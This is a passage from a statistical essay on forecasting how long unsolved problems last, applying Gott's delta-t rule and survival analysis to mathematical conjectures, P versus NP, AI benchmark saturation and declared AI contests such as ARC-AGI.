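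Monton and Kierland first reply to Caves that the 1/T prior might already describe the things that exist now, instead of everything that ever exists. If so, the prior already includes the extra weight for long lifetimes, and it shouldn't be added again. Gott similarly argues that weighting by T doesn't change the vague prior of a forecaster who has no idea of the typical lifetime. Monton and Kierland accept that neither reading of the prior is rationally required.

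The disagreement mostly disappears when there are records of actual lifetimes. Gott and his defenders agree that such records override the rule, and Caves's calculation is the right one for a record that starts from the dates when challenges were posed. The economist John Quiggin made much the same complaint in a blog post, *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007). He wrote that statisticians and social scientists had long studied such questions, for example when labour economists try to infer how long spells of unemployment last.

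Monton and Kierland also defend a weaker claim, that a greater age should often raise the estimate of the remaining lifetime, though not necessarily by as much as Gott says. They call this a "Gott-like shift". It is the broad form of the Lindy effect, and it doesn't require the assumption that the observation happens at a random moment. Caves's calculation also favours the ten-year geyser if the visitor thinks geysers might differ widely in how long they erupt. The geyser story is therefore better evidence for a prior with a long tail than for the delta-t argument.

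The philosopher Brian Weatherson found a different fault in *Against the Copernicans* (2007). His example uses two plays, but the argument also applies to two conjectures. In 2020 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 161 years and the Jacobian conjecture for 81. The rule gives the Jacobian conjecture a chance of 81/91, or 89%, of staying open for another ten years. But "both are open" had also been true for 81 years, so it gets 89% too. If both numbers are right, and the Jacobian conjecture is still open in 2030, then the Riemann hypothesis is certain to be open as well. Nobody in 2020 had grounds for that certainty, even though the Jacobian conjecture was in fact settled first, by four months.

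Readers of Weatherson's post replied that the combined state shouldn't have the same prior as its parts. If the two conjectures are independent, the chance that both stay open is the product of their separate chances, about 84%. This avoids the contradiction only by limiting what the rule applies to. A forecaster still has to decide whether to use the age of a single problem or of a whole list, and the delta-t argument provides no way to choose.

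### Balanced but inaccurate

Ord explains how the rule could do so well on plays and politicians even if the argument has these faults. His diagram shows each lifetime as a horizontal bar divided into years. Suppose someone forecasts in every year of every bar that the remaining lifetime will equal the age. The forecasts are too short in the first half of each bar and too long in the second, so half of all the forecasts err in each direction, whatever the lifetimes are. The errors balance this way even for human lifetimes, although "as long again" is an absurd forecast for a baby or a sixty-year-old.

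A forecast like this is calibrated, because it is too high as often as it is too low, but it can still be far from accurate. For example, if every challenge had a known, constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the correct median remaining lifetime for a challenge would be about 14 years, whatever its age.

| Age when someone asks | Gott's median forecast | True chance of lasting longer than that | True chance that Gott's 95% interval is right |
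|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 more months | 99% | 39% |
| 2 years | 2 more years | 90% | 98% |
| 14 years | 14 more years | 50% | 98% |
| 60 years | 60 more years | 5% | 93% |

The third column averages exactly 50% and the last exactly 95% over all the moments at which these challenges are open. But the median forecast, that a challenge will stay open as long again as it already has, is off by 20 years on average, compared with 14 years for always forecasting "14 more years". Ord notes that "as long again" is the most accurate forecast only when lifetimes follow the Pareto law with α = 1, or when the forecaster's uncertainty has that shape.

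Gott's tests therefore mainly check whether 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for theatres and governments. If every theatre in New York had closed for good the next day, the forecast would have been wrong for every show that had already run for more than 39 days. Open challenges are more likely than plays to end together, because one new AI model can attempt all of them. Just before a large advance, far more than half of the open challenges may be in the last half of their lives.

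### The Riemann hypothesis, asked in 2020

At the start of 2020, the hypothesis was 161 years old, and Gott's rule gave it a 95% chance of remaining open for another 4 to about 6,280 years. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof came a little under seven years later, on 20 November 2026, within the predicted range. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof had passed several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

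The prediction was only just right. The rule had given about a 4% chance of a proof by that date. The 90% interval would have started at eight and a half years and the 50% interval at 54 years, so the proof came too early for both. This is also not a fair test of the rule, because the hypothesis is an interesting case in 2026 only because it has just been solved. A fair test would also count conjectures that were equally old in 2020 and are still open.

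The starting date also matters a great deal, since every forecast is a multiple of the age. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the hypothesis on its list of million-dollar problems in 2000. Counting from then, the age in 2020 was 20 years, the median forecast was 2040, and the chance of a proof by November 2026 was 26%. The proof is therefore hardly a surprise if the count starts in 2000, although it is one with the other starting date.

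Over the whole life of the hypothesis, the 95% interval was right 95% of the time, as it had to be. It was wrong for roughly the first four years and again from late 2022 on. At the start of 2026, the rule put the chance of a proof that year at 0.6%. One of Weatherson's readers had raised the same problem with the Berlin Wall example, saying that anyone who relies on the method will be surprised whenever something ends.

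### When people ask

Gott's visit to Berlin had nothing to do with the Wall's age. A student who comes across an old conjecture in a textbook may be in a similar position, but many people ask about a challenge because something has just happened to it.

People often ask how long a challenge will last because somebody has just announced it. Gott himself says not to use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Weatherson's post gave a similar example, the iPhone, which was then three weeks old. Gott's formula gave it an even chance of disappearing within three more weeks and about a 0.3% chance of lasting until now. Monton and Kierland compare this to a tour bus that takes visitors to see a geyser start erupting. The visitors would see the first few minutes whether the eruption was going to last an hour or years, so they can't use those minutes to predict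 how long it will last. Likewise, if someone asks about a benchmark a month after its release, its age rules out only lifetimes shorter than a month.

We can adjust Gott's formula for this by changing the distribution of r. If people ask only at random times during the first tenth of a challenge's life, the median value of r is 1/20 and the median remaining lifetime is 19 times the age. A one-year-old challenge would then have a median of 19 more years, compared with one year under Gott's original assumption.

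People also ask how long a challenge will last when machines seem close to solving it. If they ask only in the last tenth of its lifetime, the median remaining lifetime falls to 1/19 of its age. For the Riemann hypothesis in 2020, that would have been eight and a half years. This forecast depends on the assumption that the end was near, and the evidence for that would have to come from what the machines could do. If half the questions come in the first tenth and half in the last, any number from one ninth of the age to nine times the age counts as a median, so the age alone is nearly useless for prediction.

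The number of people asking how long a problem will stay open can also grow. Gott's rule assumes that their questions are spread evenly over the problem's life, but growth concentrates them towards the end. Suppose that interest in the Riemann hypothesis had doubled every twenty years from 1859. About 95% of the questions would then have come in the second half of its life, when predicting that it would stay open for as long again would have overestimated the time left. The 95% interval would have been right for only 86% of the people who used it.

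One could correct for this by treating oneself as a random asker instead of someone at a random moment, but Caves's objection applies to that too. Gott reasons similarly about the human species when he says that a person is likely to live in a century with a high population. If the number of people asking doubles every twenty years, about half the questions about any long-lived challenge come in its last twenty years, so the median remaining lifetime would be roughly twenty years, whatever the challenge's age. But a challenge that lasts longer also attracts more questions in total, and giving it extra weight for that cancels the correction and restores the original prior. The original prior seems the better answer, because curiosity about a conjecture doesn't make it easier to prove unless some of the curious also work on it.

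## What do the lifetimes of mathematical conjectures show?

Gott and his critics agree that a record of actual lifetimes, where one exists, should replace his rule. Researchers have compiled such records for mathematical conjectures at least three times, and in two of those studies they used the records to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. That problem, which Stephen Cook stated precisely in 1971, asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one.

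### Eighteen solved problems

At the end of 2010, Arbesman and Courtland forecast in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They looked up how long 18 solved problems had lasted and calculated what share had been solved within any given number of years. P versus NP would be 53 years old in 2024, so presumably about half of the 18 had lasted 53 years or less. Hisano and Sornette recount the argument that followed among the magazine's readers in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012).

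One reader complained on the website that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved". Another replied that the method was certainly not flawed. The complaint was justified, because more than half the conjectures were still open on the longer list that Hisano and Sornette later used.

A letter in the magazine in February 2011 raised a different objection, that forecasting from old lifetimes assumes the process behind them stays the same. Over those decades and centuries, the number of mathematicians had grown a great deal, and they had gained computers, the internet and more theorems. If these changes helped them solve problems faster, forecasts based on old lifetimes would be too late. Counting only solved problems would make the forecasts too early, and we can't tell from 18 cases which effect is larger.

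### How growth hides long lifetimes

Hisano and Sornette, at ETH Zurich, returned to the question with more data. They took the roughly 160 entries in Wikipedia's list of conjectures and searched for the year each was stated and, if it had been solved, the year of its solution. They dropped 16 with uncertain dates. Of the 144 that remained, 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

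Their main difficulty was that mathematicians had been posing more and more conjectures. The number grew by about 2% a year, enough to triple it every 55 years, and this distorts the lifetimes that anyone can observe. A conjecture can have lasted 100 years only if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago, when new conjectures were appearing at about 14% of the present rate. Lifetimes that long will be rare in the data even if they are common in fact. If f(τ) is the true distribution of lifetimes, the distribution among solved conjectures is proportional to

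e^(−0.02τ) f(τ)

The table shows the effect when every conjecture has the same constant hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | True average lifetime | Average among solved conjectures | Share solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 200 years | 40 years | 20% |
| 1% a year | 100 years | 33 years | 33% |
| 2% a year | 50 years | 25 years | 50% |
| 4% a year | 25 years | 17 years | 67% |

The true average lifetime varies eightfold, while the average among solved conjectures only ranges from 17 to 40 years. The share of conjectures solved is a better guide to the true average. If the number of conjectures grows 2% a year and the hazard rate is constant, that rate is 2% times the ratio of solved conjectures to open ones.

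Hisano and Sornette used simulations instead of this shortcut. They generated artificial lists of conjectures, with the number posed growing by 2% a year, and gave each conjecture a random lifetime. They then adjusted the distribution of lifetimes until the artificial lists resembled the real one in both the lifetimes and the ratio of solved to open conjectures. They excluded everything under 20 years because the list seemed to lack many conjectures that were solved quickly. That left 42 solved and 80 open, and the constant hazard that fit best was 1% a year. The shortcut gives nearly the same answer, 2% × 42/80 = 1.05%. With all 144 conjectures it gives 1.4%. The cutoff would make no difference on a complete list with a constant hazard, so the estimate depends quite a lot on which conjectures people remember.

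### Four curves that fit equally well

If the hazard is constant, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. Hisano and Sornette also tried a log-normal distribution, an inverse Gaussian and a Burr type III, which has a power-law tail like the Pareto distribution. The distributions with roughly exponential tails seemed to fit slightly better, but the differences were not significant. They chose the exponential because it was the simplest.

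That choice was reasonable, but it matters a great deal for old conjectures. These are the median remaining lifetimes under the settings they found best for each distribution.

| Distribution | At age 50 | At age 100 | At age 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Gaussian | 32 years | 31 years | 33 years |
| Exponential | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| Log-normal | 76 years | 97 years | 133 years |
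| Burr type III | 215 years | 388 years | 721 years |

For a century-old conjecture, the forecasts range from 31 to 388 years. The Lindy effect is practically absent in the top row, while in the bottom row it is stronger than anything Gott proposed. If data on 144 conjectures can't distinguish between these curves, the 1% figure is only weak evidence that age doesn't matter.

There are also signs that the exponential doesn't quite fit. With 2% growth and a 1% hazard, the number of conjectures with a given lifetime should fall by 3% for each additional year. Beyond 20 years it fell by about 2%, and half a dozen solved conjectures lasted much longer than the model predicts. Hisano and Sornette suggest that their growth curve was too simple and that conjectures were missing from the list. Both are likely, but a hazard that falls with age would produce the same deviations.

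In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan (2019) mention the most extreme exception, the honeycomb conjecture, which says that a hexagonal grid divides a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. The conjecture appears in a record from 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If a conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in 500 million. But probably few people worked on this one for most of that time, so it isn't a very fair test.

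Hisano and Sornette wrote that mathematics had changed too much, and the data were too few, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion", and that they could not really reject the 1% model. *The Mathematical Intelligencer* published the work in 2013 under a new title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports the Kaplan–Meier curve for these conjectures, which an exponential with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely. The growing number of new conjectures doesn't bias the curve if the hazard depends only on age.

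This estimate is longer than Hisano and Sornette's. A half-life of 117 years, which Bergal's summary rounds to "about 100 years", means a hazard of 0.59% a year and an average lifetime of 169 years. Hisano and Sornette's average lifetime is 100 years, which means a hazard of 1% a year and a half-life of 69 years.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. An estimate based on 42 solved conjectures has a standard error of about 15%, which puts the hazard between 0.7% and 1.3% a year, and the two studies must have shared many conjectures anyway. The method of fitting the curve may explain more. AI Impacts used a spreadsheet to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival curve. This kind of fit weights all points equally, even those at great ages, where very few conjectures remain, and the points at the far end have the most influence on the slope. (The last point, at 750 years,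 had to be left out because the curve had reached zero there, and zero has no logarithm.) If old conjectures have a lower hazard than young ones, this method will lengthen the estimated half-life. The 117-year half-life may therefore reflect a slight Lindy effect, or just the luck of a few very old problems.

Bergal proposes using the result as a prior for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics. It would give such a problem about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years and a 45% chance within a century. Hisano and Sornette's rate would give 10% and 63%. The difference matters, but it is smaller than the differences between their four curves for old conjectures.

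### What a constant hazard would mean

If the hazard is constant, a conjecture's age doesn't help predict its remaining lifetime. The Goldbach conjecture, which dates from 1742, and a conjecture from last year would both have a median of 69 more years, or 117. The choice of starting date wouldn't matter either, whereas under Gott's rule it changes every forecast. Lipton and Regan note that P versus NP could be dated to 1956, when Kurt Gödel described it in a letter to John von Neumann, instead of 1971.

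Lipton and Regan also work out where the two approaches diverge. Gott's rule gives an 87-year-old conjecture a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years. A hazard of 1% a year gives slightly less, and the gap widens over longer periods.

*Measure is unceasing* (2023) could help test whether older conjectures are less likely to be solved. It lists 206 open conjectures with their dates and uses Laplace's rule of succession to predict how many will be solved. The 90% ranges are 6 to 16 in three years, 11 to 24 in five and 23 to 40 in ten. If each conjecture instead had a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the totals would be about 6, 10 and 20. Unfortunately, the dozens of solutions with AI that djbinder reports for 2026 fall within the five- and ten-year periods. The ages of the solved conjectures would be a better test than the totals, because Laplace's rule makes a ten-year-old conjecture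 more than eight times as likely to be solved in the next year as a hundred-year-old one, while a constant hazard makes them equally likely.

### Why a constant hazard is surprising

As the number of mathematicians grows, they should solve problems faster. If their number grew by 2% a year and each conjecture's chance of being solved rose in proportion, that chance would double every 35 years. The hazard should therefore rise with a conjecture's age, because the workforce grows as the conjecture gets older. In the curves that Hisano and Sornette fitted, the number of solutions does grow faster than the number of conjectures, at 3.5% a year.

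Perhaps the extra mathematicians were working on extra conjectures. In Hisano and Sornette's simulations, each mathematician poses the same number of conjectures a year, so the number of conjectures grows with the number of mathematicians. If mathematicians spread their work evenly over the open conjectures, the effort on each one would stay about the same, and its hazard might too. But they don't, and much of what they learn while working on one conjecture helps with others.

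The other possibility is that the easier conjectures are resolved first, as in the mixtures of easy and hard challenges, and that growing effort roughly cancels the resulting drop in the hazard. That would be something of a coincidence. A 200-year-old conjecture would then be harder than a new one that people were working on just as much. Age would therefore help a forecaster who knew how much work was going into each conjecture, even though the survival curve for the whole group would look as if age were irrelevant.

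### P versus NP after 2024

Hisano and Sornette ended with their own forecast, a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They called the earlier 50% "rather optimistic but still of the right order of magnitude". They mention growth in the number of mathematicians as an input but don't show the calculation. However, 41% matches 1 − exp(−0.53), the chance that a problem with a 1% hazard per year is solved within 53 years, the time from 1971 to 2024.

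If that is where the number comes from, it wrongly includes the 41 of the 53 years that had already passed by 2012. With a constant hazard, only the years ahead matter, and twelve years at 1% a year give about an 11% chance of a solution. Arbesman and Courtland seem to have made the same mistake of counting from 1971.

The year 2024 passed without a solution, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described the question as still unsettled on 28 November 2026, after 55 years. Arbesman and Courtland had given a 50% chance that it would remain unsolved through 2024, and Hisano and Sornette 59%. The corrected calculation gives 89%. Someone who had found the 50% and 89% forecasts equally credible beforehand should now be 64% confident in the 89% forecast. The shift is small because this is a single case, and a good 50% forecast fails to come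 true half the time. If ten unrelated conjectures had received the same two forecasts and all stayed open, the odds would be about 300 to 1 in favor of the 89% forecast.

The outcome for P versus NP helps even less with the question of age. Hisano and Sornette's four distributions put its chance of staying open from 2012 to 2024 between 79% and 91%, so nobody could choose between them based on this result.

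None of these forecasts uses any information about the problem itself. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P does not equal NP was "not far". Two days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs about a mathematical problem related to P versus NP. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the forecast chance of a solution in the following year would be 1% both before and after this news.

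## How long have AI benchmarks and declared AI contests lasted?

AI benchmarks seem to end much sooner than mathematical conjectures, but most accounts of how long they last are impressions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that early image sets such as MNIST and ImageNet drove research for years and says the cycle now takes months, but it lists no lifetimes. In a 2022 survey in *Nature Communications*, Ott and colleagues found that saturation was common but gave no numerical test for it. Such impressions can also become outdated quickly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a researcher discussing the university's AI Index said that most benchmarks were reaching a point, at 80–90% accuracy, where "we cannot do much better". But by late 2025, at least five models scored above 98% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics questions.

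### Sixty benchmarks in one snapshot

For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

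*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls a benchmark saturated if nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are near the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. The paper gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019.

Their index of saturation measures only the first condition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, then

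SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²)

On MATH-500, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth best was 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92, in the "very high" band.

The index divides by the square root of n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. The researchers chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Under the usual formula, with all 500 questions counted, the gap on MATH-500 is 1.4 standard errors and the index is 0.14, or "low". When the researchers tested this change, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding which ones have ended.

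LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. This is closer to stagnation under the researchers' definition.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as saturated, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. The paper doesn't give the share for the ages in between, but the totals imply about half. From youngest to oldest, the three age bands had an average index of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. The trend is weak, and the researchers say it isn't statistically significant. The youngest and oldest bands have only about twenty benchmarks each, so the 12-point difference between their saturated shares has a margin of error of about 30 points.

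In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of test length comes partly from how the index is calculated. The same gap between scores amounts to more standard errors on a longer test, so a longer test gets a lower index even if the models do equally well on it. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had stayed unsaturated for years.

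*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no detectable difference in saturation between benchmarks with secret test questions and those with public ones. This is surprising, since secrecy should stop models from memorising the answers, but only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private (4 in another version of the paper), too few to rule out a useful effect. The comparison of answer formats is more reliable. The 28 benchmarks with fixed choices and the 31 with free answers were of similar age and about equally saturated. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Popular benchmarks were more saturated, but the link with citations was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age.

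### A rising share can hide a falling hazard

The share of challenges already solved, 1 − S(t), rises with age whenever the hazard rate is above zero, even if that rate is falling. So "saturation rises with age" is not evidence that old benchmarks are due to end. For example, with the falling hazard from the first section and half of all new challenges solved within twenty years, about 29% are solved by age 5 and 62% by age 40, even though the chance of solving a remaining challenge in the next year keeps falling.

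To learn about the hazard, we have to ask how fast the share rises. Suppose for the moment that a saturated benchmark stays saturated and that benchmarks of all ages follow the same survival curve. The youngest band is centred on an age of about 1 year and the oldest on about 7¼ years. The shares still unsaturated are 57.1% and 45.5%, which gives these average hazard rates:

first year: −ln(0.571)/1 = 0.56, or 56% a year

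next 6¼ years: ln(0.571/0.455)/6.25 = 0.036, or 3.6% a year

If the first rate had continued, 98% of the oldest band would have been saturated, instead of 54.5%. On this reading, the hazard falls by a factor of about fifteen, which is a strong Lindy effect, so the finding that seemed to support "it is due" is evidence against it.

The same two numbers would also fit if age had no effect and the hazard depended only on the calendar year. The researchers looked at each benchmark once, around the end of 2025, when the young benchmarks had been tested only on recent models and the old ones had also been tested for years on weak models. The oldest band went through the same final year as the youngest, plus the 6¼ years before it. If only the calendar year matters, the same arithmetic gives a hazard of 3.6% a year until late 2024 and 56% in the year after that.

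For a seven-year-old benchmark that was still unsaturated in late 2025, the first account gives a median remaining lifetime of 19 years, and the second gives 15 months if the hazard stays at its latest level. Statisticians call a snapshot like this current-status data, because it records only whether each case had ended by the time somebody looked. Settling the matter would require checking the same benchmarks again a year later, rather than adding more to the snapshot. By then, about 4% of the old unsaturated benchmarks should have become saturated under the first account and 43% under the second.

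The way the researchers chose benchmarks probably also excluded some that had saturated. Developers tend to stop reporting scores on a test that no longer separates their models, so an old benchmark that saturated before 2022 had little chance of appearing in five reports. The old benchmarks in the sample are therefore disproportionately those that lasted. This would understate the share of older benchmarks that saturated and exaggerate the fall in the hazard.

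A saturated benchmark can also recover if one new model scores well above the rest, and a survival curve can't handle cases that end more than once. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) avoids this problem for 14 benchmarks by calling a benchmark saturated when the best score so far passes 90%. That score never goes down, so each benchmark ends only once, on a definite date.

How long a benchmark lasted still depends on what score counts as solving it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023. A model first beat human experts on its hardest subset in September 2024, and the best score passed 90% in November 2025. GPQA therefore lasted ten months if the threshold is beating human experts, or two years if it is 90%.

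### Thirteen contests with a finishing line

Declared contests are easier to date. The table covers thirteen well-known ones. It leaves out three difficult question sets, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, because their makers didn't name a score that would end them. Each lifetime runs from the declaration to the first time a machine met the criterion, even if the prize was no longer on offer by then. A plus sign marks a challenge still unmet when the record stopped.

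| Challenge | Criterion | Declared | Met | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize | Beat the world chess champion in a match | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |
| Ing Prize | Beat a professional-level player at Go | 1985 | 2015 | 30 |
| Loebner Prize, gold medal | Pass for human in a test with text, sound and images | 1990 | Contest ended in 2019 | 29+ |
| RoboCup | Beat the football World Cup holders with a team of humanoid robots | 1997 | Open | 29+ |
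| DARPA Grand Challenge | Drive a long desert course with no human control in ten hours | 2002 | 2005 | 3 |
| Arimaa Challenge | Beat three top players at Arimaa, a board game | 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | Drive 60 miles in mock city traffic in six hours | 2006 | 2007 | 1.5 |
| Netflix Prize | Predict film ratings 10% better than Netflix did | 2006 | 2009 | 3 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out what 90% of ambiguous pronouns refer to | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
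| ARC-AGI-1 | Solve 85% of hidden visual puzzles | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2019 | 2025 | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve 85% of harder hidden puzzles, offline | 2025 | 2026 | 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Score 100% on interactive puzzles under contest rules | 2026 | Open | 0.7+ |

The most recent challenge to end is ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the contest, reported that 1,455 teams had entered that year and that the best had scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this was the first time anyone had won the contest's grand prize.

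In the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the whole list, ARC-AGI-3 leaves the count first, unsolved at age 0.7. Twelve challenges remain, so each solution lowers the curve by one twelfth until RoboCup and the Loebner Prize leave the count at age 29.

| Age in years | Challenges solved by then | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.33 |
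| 17 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 |

The median lifetime is six years, compared with a half-life of 69 or 117 years in the studies of conjectures. With so few cases, the standard error at the median is 0.14, so the true share still open at six years could easily be 30% or 70%. The final drop to zero is an artifact of the Go challenge being the only one under observation for 30 years, and it doesn't mean that RoboCup's challenge will be met next year.

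Part of the difference from conjectures may be that contest organisers often choose tasks they know to be possible, whereas nobody can be sure that an open conjecture can be proved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two ordinary people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task before the contest opened.

### Early years and late years

We can estimate the hazard rate over a range of ages by dividing the number of challenges solved at those ages by the total years that challenges spent open at those ages. In their first ten years, the thirteen challenges spent a combined 79 years open and seven were solved, a hazard rate of 9% a year. After their tenth year, they spent another 67 years open and three were solved, a rate of 4% a year. The hazard rate seems to halve after the tenth year, as the Lindy effect requires, but with only ten solutions, the true change could be anything from a doubling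 to a nearly eightfold fall.

Splitting the list by date of declaration gives a more interesting reason for doubt.

| | First ten years of age | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen | 7 solved in 79 years (9% a year) | 3 in 67 (4%) |
| Declared before 2000 | 0 in 40 (0%) | 2 in 65 (3%) |
| Declared since 2000 | 7 in 39 (18%) | 1 in 2 (50%) |

The hazard falls with age in the full list but rises in each part of it. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because the four challenges from before 2000 contribute nearly all of the data on later ages. Each of them lasted at least 17 years, while none of the newer ones has lasted more than 12. The apparent Lindy effect could therefore come entirely from the difference between old and new challenges, in which case it would not show how the hazard changes as a single challenge ages.

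The evidence for a rise within each part is no stronger. The 50% figure comes from Arimaa alone, which was solved after 12 years. The gap between old and new challenges may also partly reflect which contests people remember, since a contest from the 1980s that a machine won within two years would be less famous today than the Fredkin Prize. Adding a few such forgotten contests would raise the early hazard and narrow the gap.

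### When did the challenge start, and has it ended?

Peterson (1997) reports that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up the Fredkin Prize in 1980, and the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* also reports that it was awarded 17 years after it was set up. The challenge lasted 40 years if counted from 1957, when Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (*Computers and Chess*).

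The earlier date for chess leaves the median for the thirteen challenges at six years, because chess was already in the slower half. But the share still open at age 20 rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the hazard after the tenth year drops from 4% to 3%, which makes the Lindy effect look stronger.

Other challenges could be given later starting dates. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, but the prize for scoring 85% dates from June 2024, only half a year before a model passed that mark. The Winograd challenge dates from 2011 and its prize from 2014. Using the prize dates shortens their lifetimes to half a year and five years, but the median is still six years. A few disputed starting dates therefore have little effect on the result for a group of challenges. They matter more when forecasting a single challenge, especially under Gott's rule. In 1996, when the chess challenge had one year left, that rule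 would have given it a median of 16 or 39 more years, depending on the starting date.

Disputes about the criterion have a larger effect on the median. The IMO Grand Challenge originally required formal proofs from an open-source program released before the competition. The best-known gold-medal results of July 2025 came from closed models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. If the original criterion applies, those results don't meet the challenge, and we know only that it lasted at least six years. Treating it as right-censored at that age raises the list's median from six years to eight.

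Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the testing arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With an adapter from the model's provider, the same model scored 99.9%, according to an EconoTimes report from October 2026. A later version reached 100% with an adapter, Faisal reports, while the best entry in the contest itself scored 72.56%. The challenge was therefore solved within nine months if the criterion is whether any machine can do the puzzles, but it remains unsolved if a team must win under the contest rules.

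### Prizes that nobody won

Three of the thirteen prizes ended without a winner. The Ing Prize for Go expired in 2000, after 15 years. The best program in the 2016 Winograd contest got 58% of the pronouns right, and the sponsor had stopped offering the prize by 2018. The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019, with the gold medal still unclaimed.

A challenge can continue after its prize ends. People could still test programs at Go and on Winograd's pronouns, so the table counts both challenges as unsolved until a machine met the criterion, in 2015 for Go and 2019 for the pronouns. This method is best where it is possible, because it uses the full record. The Loebner medal's criterion depended on the contest's own judges, so nobody could test for it after the contest ended, and that case is right-censored at 29 years.

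A researcher studying the prizes instead of the tasks would have to decide how to treat all three. The choice hardly affects the median, but it changes the estimated share of challenges still open after 20 years by a factor of three.

| Treatment of the three prizes | Median lifetime | S(20) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the task where possible | 6 years | 0.25 |
| Right-censor when the prize ends | 6 years | 0.27 |
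| Count as solved when the prize ends | 6 years | 0.17 |
| Assume that no machine ever succeeds | 6 years | 0.33 |
| Leave out | 5 years | 0.11 |

Leaving out abandoned contests is the worst choice. Organisers usually give up on a contest after it has gone unwon for some time, so this removes long lifetimes and keeps short ones. Averaging only the solved challenges is a more severe form of the same mistake.

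Right-censoring comes close to the right answer here, even though one would expect abandoned challenges to be harder than others of their age. In the two cases that can be checked, a program passed 90% on Winograd's pronouns about a year after the prize ended, but Go took another 15 years. When nobody can follow a task after its prize ends, the third and fourth rows bound the answer, because one is calculated as if the task was solved immediately and the other as if it will never be solved. For these thirteen challenges, the share still open at age 20 would be between 17% and 33%.

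A sponsor might instead want to know how likely it is that somebody will collect the money. Withdrawal is then one of the possible outcomes, so censoring it gives the wrong answer. Excluding ARC-AGI-3, which is too young to count, somebody won eight of the other twelve challenges within 20 years, while they were still on offer. Two more had lapsed by that age and two were still running. The chance of a winner within 20 years is therefore 67%. The right-censored curve gives 73%, because it estimates the chance if no sponsor had ever given up.

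## Does growing effort cancel the effect of age?

Contests declared since 2000 fell much sooner than older ones, and the benchmark data fit a sudden rise in the hazard around 2025 as well as they fit a Lindy effect. Both patterns would make sense if a year of work on AI now achieves far more than a year did in 1980. If so, one could object to using age at all, because the decades when only a few researchers with slow computers worked on a challenge are weak evidence of its difficulty. Its chance of falling should also climb every year as effort grows.

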